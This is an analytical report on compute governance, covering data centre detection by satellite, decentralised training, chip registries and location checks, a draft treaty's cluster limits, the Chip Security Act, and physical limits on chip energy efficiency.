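The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The difference reflects rising efficiency, with each watt supporting about 40 per cent more computing every year. Developers have used that gain to do more computing in larger sites rather than to build smaller ones, and the buildings have become easier to find.

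Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the biggest in November at about 1,037 megawatts. This is the site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and it can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. It cost about $35 billion, more than Sevilla's estimate of the investment in the whole of Bitcoin. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is precise enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether a frontier-sized site exists.

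Growth at the frontier could still slow. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely on a supply that grows half as fast. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require a faster build-out, which would be difficult with spending already approaching $1 trillion a year. If frontier training slowed to 2.5-fold growth while decentralised training kept up its 20-fold pace, a thousandfold gap would close in a little over three years. But decentralised projects rely on the same chip factories, and a shortage that held back Microsoft or Google would also leave fewer idle chips for others to rent.

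### Leaders can adopt the same methods

Kryś and colleagues doubt that better methods would give a group with little hardware a lasting advantage, because leading companies can usually adopt any innovation in decentralised training that improves on what they already do. They also point out that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Most groups can't afford the best hardware, whatever their methods, because fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

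However, a method that overcomes slow links helps most where links are slow, so it can narrow the gap between scattered and concentrated hardware of the same total capacity, but it can't make 160 chips perform like 100,000.

The methods have mostly moved in the other direction, from large developers to smaller ones. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, the low-communication method that the start-up Prime Intellect used to train its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet. The laboratory has continued the work for its own purposes, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for training across distant data centres that tolerates hardware failures. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says in the Transformer article that Microsoft has signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites. In another Epoch AI study, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov sketched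 a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but they expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

When one organisation distributes training in this way, each building can be smaller, but Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that this would still not hide a frontier run. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute, even across several locations, and a government could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts. The separate sites would still be big, and laying enough fibre between them would require conspicuous construction. However, this argument relies partly on records of chips and customers, not only on the size of buildings.

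### What could still happen elsewhere

With frontier training runs growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold gap in compute amounts to only a little over four years, and better algorithms and data can shorten the lag in ability. Covenant-72B matched a model less than three years old. Sevilla expects decentralised models not to trail very far behind the frontier, and concedes that they limit what regulation can achieve if enforcement depends on finding large data centres.

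Legal thresholds make the problem more immediate because they stay fixed while the frontier moves. Starting from Covenant-72B, growth of 20-fold a year would bring decentralised runs to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year, and to the American states' threshold of 10^26 before the end of 2027. The smaller projects of 2026 suggest that it will take longer. A decentralised group could still cross both thresholds while far behind the leaders, who would by then be training with much more compute. That lag would only delay dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability.

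Most of these estimates concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. A group that starts from an open-weight model can skip it. Reinforcement learning, a later phase that developers now use heavily, requires machines to exchange updates less often. Kryś and colleagues expect it to suit scattered hardware better, as does Transformer. Erdil considered the effects of reinforcement learning highly uncertain. If a growing share of a model's ability comes from it, comparisons of pretraining compute will understate what a small group can do.

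The argument also applies least to modest sites with a single owner. Epoch AI has catalogued 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Total AI capacity had already reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so at least a third lies outside the catalogue, partly because Epoch AI concentrates on new and very large sites. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. The thousand H100s that could reach the European threshold within a year draw little more than one megawatt, and an owner with that many chips could train on them without volunteers, cryptocurrency or a new training method.

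## The view that chips should be tracked as well as buildings

Some researchers want overseers to track chips, purchases and people as well as buildings, because even a small site depends on suppliers and workers. A satellite would probably miss a one-megawatt site, but someone has to sell the owner its thousand H100s, for about $30 million, and others have to deliver, install and repair them. These researchers accept that facilities may become smaller or more scattered, but argue that oversight can still work if it no longer depends on size alone.

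### What is visible from outside

The largest sites remain easy to find and fairly easy to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a method that starts with satellite images of cooling equipment. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a big site has to release outdoors. Epoch's analysts count and measure the chillers, cooling towers and fans to estimate how much heat they could remove. This gives the power of the whole site, typically about 1.3 times what the computers draw. The analysts then use that figure and whatever they know about the type of chip to work out the number of H100-equivalents.

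According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, a site's true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Permits and company statements can narrow the range.

Finding a site is often harder than measuring it. The catalogue began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute manufacturers had delivered worldwide. It has grown a great deal since, but analysts usually need a news story, a rumour or a database entry to find a site. Epoch AI warns that some data centres will have none of these, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who rents the chips inside.

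The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses a similar threshold. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify the main halls with their pale, flat roofs, the substations, the cooling towers and the rows of backup generators. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The study examined a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that company announcements didn't always match the activity at the sites.

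Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The study concedes that no camera can see a chip through a roof, and claims only that images can confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Such images are enough to check whether a government has declared its biggest sites, but they don't help with small ones. Ansari reports that BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. This is less than 1/300 of the power of the smallest site in the federation's study.

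### Registering every cluster above 16 chips

The most far-reaching proposal for tracking chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think artificial superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, but smaller runs would not need approval. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because their developers have already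 done most of the work.

An overseer can't enforce limits this low by looking for enormous buildings, because a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The draft therefore requires owners to house any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to make a first register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. They would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their hardware, though those with small clusters might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

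Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would come near the limit by accident. The chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, at 8-bit precision and half their top speed. A cluster also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s, even if it computes more slowly.

The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned level, when Scher and colleagues want each size registered, and which tools they rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

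| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration | Most useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting duties, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite images |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting duties, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Reporting duties, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, police work against illegal sales |
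| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting duties, payments to owners, police work against illegal sales |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Satellite images are no longer among the most useful tools for finding clusters once they shrink to a thousand chips, and finding smaller ones resembles ordinary policing. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. A cluster just over that limit could finish a banned run at about the time officials expected to find it, which leaves little room for delay.

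Unusually, the draft also restricts research on hardware. The restrictions cover the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which research to prohibit and which to supervise. The stated reason for restricting chip design is that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to conceal. Research into consumer hardware that can train models efficiently might also be restricted.

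Better algorithms would undermine the limit even faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to cover the same level of ability. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. They agree with those who expect efficiency gains to outrun monitoring, so they also want to stop most research on more efficient training. Without the research limits, the register would work for only a few years.

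### Checking what the chips do

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check another's use of chips without seeing its secrets. The report, largely by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews.

It divides the problem into four claims that an inspector must confirm. The first is that developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they say. The second is that those models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The third is that the declared activities account for all the computing done in known data centres. The fourth is that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the claim with the weakest check,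 so strong evidence for three claims gives little assurance if the remaining one is easy to fake.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. One layer uses security features inside the chip. These could make the chip start only with approved software and keep a protected log of its work, which an inspector could analyse confidentially. This gives the clearest view of a chip's activity, but it requires rivals to trust the same hardware and its maker. Existing chips that aren't secure enough might need replacing.

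Two more layers use separate devices that technicians could fit to existing machines. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would estimate how much computing a site had done. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the declared work and check that it accounted for the estimated total. Engineers still have to develop the devices and ways to interpret their data, and the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

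The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. All three depend on people, need no new technology, and have precedents in arms control. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Their scope is also much narrower than the draft treaty's. They consider thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and leave out smaller uses partly to limit government intrusion. Chip security features and network taps might also work for small deployments. Power readings probably would not, because a small amount of computing falls within the margin of error. The six layers therefore offer good prospects for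 checking large declared sites, but much weaker ones for the thousand-chip cluster that satellites miss.

### Following a chip after its sale

A chip registry is the simplest of the tracking tools and needs no new hardware. Officials could use the sales records that manufacturers, distributors and server makers already have to list who bought which chips, then check whether the buyers still have them. Governments could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term, although a customer might spread its work over several providers. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when loose chips are accumulating into a cluster, not for a register of every chip.

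Registries go out of date when owners resell chips or smugglers move them, and location checks could help. One method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of *c* and networks add delays, so the chip is usually much closer than that.

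Several servers can narrow the area further, typically to a country or region rather than a building. An export official could use this to check whether a chip is still in Malaysia, but it doesn't show what the chip is being used for, and a chip that is off or disconnected can't reply. Many modern AI chips have security features that could support location checks after a software update. However, Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline the update, and they don't expect current chips to withstand a determined government.

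Time-limited licences would go further. A chip would stop working when its licence expired or when it had used up an allowance of computation, and the owner would need a new licence from the authority. In one design that Ansari describes, engineers would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks with 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. This design is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

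H100s already have counters that record their operations, and a cooperative cloud company could use these for reporting. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and they offer little protection against an owner who wants to alter the readings. Real licences need new chips, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Scher and colleagues think it would realistically take two to five years to develop a version that could resist states with a lot to lose if caught. They hope technicians could then adapt existing chips within another year or two, if officials already knew where the chips were.

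Until then, built-in controls would leave out the hardware already in use. This stock will shrink as a share of the world's computing power, because AI chips usually last only a few years and sales keep growing. But a smaller share does little to reduce the danger if the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system, since a thousand old H100s can do as much training in 2030 as they can today.

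### American law in late 2026

The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. Congress has yet to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law.

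The Chip Security Act requires less than its reputation suggests. The text that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the department choose among software, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would be enough. The department would have a year to impose the first requirements, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, since officials would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, which a buyer can't prepare for. The objection is fair if audits are meant to catch dishonest buyers, although the department could choose to make them unannounced.

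The committee's text applies to chips when somebody exports them or transfers them abroad. On its face, it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States or chips already abroad that don't change hands. It also makes a central record of exported chips and their users optional. The text would help stop smuggling but wouldn't create the register that Scher and colleagues want.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, recalled Nvidia's staff saying privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. But on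 30 November, Eastland reports, it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. The announcement is much better evidence of feasibility than a private remark, at least for companies that cooperate.

A separate rule covers some chips that are already installed, because it regulates their use rather than their shipment. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes this Commerce Department requirement, in force since 19 November. When a firm with its headquarters in China begins renting a large amount of capacity on controlled chips that an overseas data centre has already installed, the operator may need a licence. The rule still depends on the operator applying for the licence, or on someone else noticing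 that it hasn't.

### The gap that people and money might close

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that registering clusters by size alone leaves a gap, because newer training methods don't need all the hardware in one large facility. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and thresholds that account for a cluster's memory as well as its arithmetic. The draft treaty already includes such thresholds. Forensic accounting means searching financial records for spending that an organisation's declared activities don't explain. It suits this problem because hardware for serious training is expensive wherever the owner puts it.

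Whistleblowing can expose a project that has left few physical traces. The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting, and offer asylum to those who needed it. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying informants. They rate such programmes as very useful for checking on other countries, for clusters of any size larger than a single chip, but only somewhat useful to a government searching at home, where it has stronger powers.

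The number of people who know about a project matters more here than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A state programme that employed dozens of them, along with electricians and chip suppliers, would have many potential informants, while a handful of engineers fine-tuning a downloaded model would have very few. Baker and colleagues don't expect people-based methods to be reliable against small deployments.

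### Privacy, cost and determined states

Lowering the size at which clusters are monitored brings more people under observation. The draft treaty would also have officials track the employment of some researchers and interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument will persuade only readers who share their view of the danger. Baker and colleagues offer safeguards that don't depend on that view: restricting inspection to very large users, analysing data without exposing it, and requiring several parties to approve any use of a mechanism that can disable chips.

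Falling hardware prices could also erode the exemption for individuals. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, hardware worth $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $31,000 in 2035. By then, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would apply to small firms and some enthusiasts. No fixed limit could both spare ordinary buyers and contain a given level of AI ability for long, because the first aim would require raising the limit as chips got cheaper and the second would require lowering it as algorithms improved.

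The financial cost depends on the scheme. A register built from sales records is cheap. The treaty would require governments to staff inspections for years, build secure facilities and compensate some owners. Scher and colleagues concede that it would also hurt industry and financial markets and delay useful AI. Location software is a modest burden for Nvidia's customers by comparison.

A hostile state is the hardest case, because it can order its own officials to ignore violations. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a register based on official sales would probably be incomplete from the start. The treaty provides for inspections of suspect sites at 24 hours' notice, but its executive council must agree to them. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection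 of its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence agencies to monitor the other. Baker and colleagues observe that an inspector may also treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

Ansari argues that monitoring hardware is good enough if tampering leaves evidence, even if the hardware can be defeated. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard. However, the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are the furthest from working.

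### Chips that are not GPUs

A register must define what belongs in it, and today's definitions are based on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. The draft treaty defines AI chips broadly, as circuits designed mainly for AI and any other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for it. This seems to cover in-memory and analog chips for running models. But the draft also treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced" chips, which it defines as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one. An AI chip made with an older, coarser process would therefore fall outside the definition, however much computation it could do.

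Analog chips would also be hard to rate. The draft rates a chip by its multiplications and additions per second times the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. An analog chip multiplies by passing a current through a circuit, and its precision depends on noise as well as on the digital inputs. If officials rated such a chip at 8 bits instead of 16, its score would halve and an owner could hold twice as many before registering. The alternative test, memory capacity, would work only if the rules counted the cells that do the arithmetic as memory.

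Supply-chain checks rest on similar assumptions. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in today's AI chips. They note that inspectors can also recognise an AI chip by this memory. But a chip that stores the model's weights where it does the arithmetic may not need it. Inspectors would also have to measure how much computing an unfamiliar chip does per watt before they could estimate its work from a power reading.

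Lawmakers could fix the definitions fairly easily, for example by dropping the 28-nanometre condition and testing how fast a chip runs a standard model. The draft treaty lets its technical body propose such changes. But officials would have to know that the chips existed, and then extend the system to manufacturers it had never covered. Sales records, financial investigations and informants would work much as before, because they don't depend on how a chip does its arithmetic.

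## How much more efficient digital chips can become

Ordinary digital chips improve every year, so an overseer has to plan for smaller and cheaper clusters even if no unfamiliar kind of chip reaches the market. Past progress gives a fair idea of how fast chips will improve, but estimates of where improvement might stop, which rely on the physics of silicon, are much rougher.

### Work per watt and work per dollar

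The usual estimate, that computation per watt grows by about 40 per cent a year, appears in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). It put the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The trend may be a little slower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, pairs the 40 per cent with a doubling time of 2.7 years. But 40 per cent growth doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a 2.7-year doubling is only 29 per cent a year. The overview's example fits the slower rate better. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which works out at 32 per cent a year.

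Work per dollar has recently grown faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and finds growth of 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66). Work per dollar barely grew until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with one big change of generation are weak evidence of a new trend, and over the longer record work per dollar doubled every two and a half years, or grew 32 per cent a year. The calculation also uses peak speeds from data sheets, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

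Over the longer period, computation per dollar and computation per watt have risen at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws roughly as much power as it used to, as Epoch AI points out. A project that spends a fixed sum on chips therefore gets far more computation over time from the same electricity, but becomes no less conspicuous. Only a project that needs a fixed amount of computation can spend less on chips and draw less power as they improve.

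Some of the past gains will be hard to repeat. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go lower. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put growth in raw operations per second at about 20 per cent a year. The rest of the gains in speed came from lower precision and tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks.

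### Why memory lags behind

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's 2023 study of hardware trends, copied on Longterm Wiki, found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years.

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units on the same piece of silicon. Memory chips are harder to shrink because they store each bit as a small electric charge, and a cell that is too small can't hold enough charge to be read reliably. Memory bandwidth depends on how many connections run between the memory and the processor and how fast each one switches, and the edge of a chip has limited room for connections. Manufacturers work around this limit with stacked high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from three companies.

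Moving data also takes a lot of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical figures of about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to read one bit from memory and 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. For Llama 3 405B, reading all 810 gigabytes of weights once would take about 32 joules, and the arithmetic for one token about 0.12. If the machine serves one user at a time, an arithmetic circuit that used no energy would save less than 1 per cent of the combined energy. Reading the weights takes much less energy per token in training, because each reading serves thousands of tokens.

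Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 shows how much memory affects speed. The two chips have the same processor, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 instead of 80, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, that change alone raised inference throughput by up to 1.9 times. By the article's calculation, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster from the A100 to Nvidia's new Rubin generation, while memory bandwidth grew 11-fold. This somewhat overstates how far memory has fallen behind, because lower-precision numbers also take up less memory.

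Designers have responded by putting more effort into memory and links, and chips' inference performance has recently grown faster than their arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for arithmetic speed, memory and links. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, has eight times the modelled capacity of an H200, but that Rubin has only about 2.2 times that of a GB300. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached about half of its modelled throughput.

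Nvidia's own results show a larger gain, with about 61,000 simultaneous agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. No trend in chip efficiency would produce a gain of that size in one generation. The tested system joins 72 chips with very fast links, and much of the gain probably comes from sharing one large model among many users. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off behind this sharing, in which an operator can lower the cost of each token by accepting slower output for each user. Someone running a single copy on a small machine has few users to share the cost among, so they will see much less of the improvement.

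### A run of 10^26 FLOP, worked through

Suppose a developer wants to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At 40 per cent of its top speed, one H100 performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

in that time, so the run takes about 29,000 of them. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 20 megawatts. In standard servers they draw 37, and storage and networking bring the total to roughly 40. A complete site would need nearer 50, since Epoch AI finds that the chips account for only about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre. That is already at the lower edge of what the Federation of American Scientists' satellite study tried to cover, before any further gain in efficiency.

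To bring 40 megawatts down to one, chips must do 40 times as much work per watt. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, this takes ln 40 / ln 1.4 ≈ 11 years. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs a tenth as many chips and a tenth of the power, or 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, so it needs only a fourfold gain to reach one megawatt.

| Yearly gain in work per watt | Years until 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs 1 MW | Years until 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs 1 MW |
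|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 11 | 4 |
| 29 per cent (doubling every 2.7 years) | 14 | 5 |
| 20 per cent | 20 | 8 |

If we count from the H100's release in 2022, the power needed for the larger run would fall to one megawatt in about 2033 on the fastest trend and 2042 on the slowest. A developer who let the run take a year instead of 100 days would need only 11 megawatts with H100s, and that would fall to one megawatt in about seven years if efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year.

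A sudden 100-fold gain would equal nearly 14 years of progress at the fastest rate. It would cut the larger run's power needs to 400 kilowatts and the smaller run's to 40 kilowatts, about as much as four of today's servers use. The number of chips needed would depend on the kind of gain. If each chip kept its speed and used a hundredth of the power, the developer would still have to buy, house and connect 29,000 chips for the larger run. Only 290 would be needed if each chip did 100 times as much work for the same power.

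Either way, the cluster would still count as 29,000 H100-equivalents, far above the draft treaty's limit of 16. But it would use less electricity, and perhaps fewer machines, which would make it harder for officials to find.

The price would fall too. At $30,000 each, 29,000 H100s cost about $870 million. After 11 years, the same capacity would cost about $41 million if work per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, or $11 million if it grew at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year. More efficient use of power has contributed little to the fall in price so far, since by Ho and colleagues' figures, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

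### Where physics sets a limit

Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Most of the electricity a CMOS chip uses turns into heat when the chip switches transistors and charges the wires between them. Some current also leaks through transistors that are switched off, but modern designs have reduced this leakage so much that it hardly affects the limit on efficiency.

Landauer's principle sets the lowest conceivable energy use. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21, which is *kT* without the ln 2, but this error is small compared with their other uncertainties.) An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation, about 250 million times as much. Conventional chips can't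 close most of that gap, because an operation involves many switching events and each one needs much more energy than the minimum.

If a transistor stored a bit with only the Landauer energy, the thermal motion of its atoms would flip it at random. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy, and Ho and colleagues allow from 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch. They then estimate how many transistors must switch for one operation on 4-bit numbers, the least demanding format in use. A bare multiplier circuit has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them, or 30, switch at any moment. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number of switches to 3,000. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are 1.7 × 10^−19 joules per switch and 300 switches, which multiply to about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation.

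The energy spent on wires is

*E* = *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

where *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), *L* the average length of a wire, *N* the number of wires charged per operation and *V* the voltage. With today's values, charging a single wire 240 nanometres long at 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10^−17 joules, roughly 8,000 times the Landauer minimum. Capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007, so savings have to come mainly from shorter wires and lower voltage. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink. Voltage has more effect because it enters as a square, but below a few tenths of a volt a transistor no longer switches off cleanly, and leakage eats up the savings. Ho and colleagues allow 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

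They drew random values from all these ranges, many of which span a factor of ten or more, and arrived at a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100 at 16 bits, they divided by 16, because the size of a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The resulting limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, chips would reach the limit by about 2038; at 29 per cent, they would reach it by about 2043.

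The limit could plausibly lie anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, because one standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way. The estimate also depends on how efficiency is converted between number formats. Halving the precision only about doubles the speed of existing chips, whereas the simple multiplier would gain fourfold. A B200 performs 9 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second on about 1,000 watts, and the limit measured directly at 4 bits is about 500 times that efficiency.

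At the central estimate, the 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example would need about 190 kilowatts. If the uncertainty in that estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the 40-fold gain needed for one megawatt is physically possible, and about a two in three chance that a 100-fold gain is. Doing the run in 100 days on the 10 kilowatts of a single present-day server would take a 4,000-fold gain, which has about a 3 per cent chance of being possible. These odds depend on the estimated ranges, and Ho and colleagues call their work a first-pass attempt. The odds also depend on cooling, networking and memory improving as much as arithmetic does.

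That last assumption is optimistic. The estimate counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out trips to external memory, so a complete machine would be less efficient. Other exclusions could make the estimate too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues consider only digital chips that keep memory and logic apart, which excludes in-memory and analog designs. They also exclude optical links, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic, which recovers most of the energy in each switch instead of losing it as heat. Of these, only reversible logic could get below the Landauer bound, and it would require a very different kind of circuit.

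### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what one current AI chip draws. People often cite this as evidence that computing hardware can become much more efficient. It does show that no law of physics requires a generally intelligent system to use megawatts.

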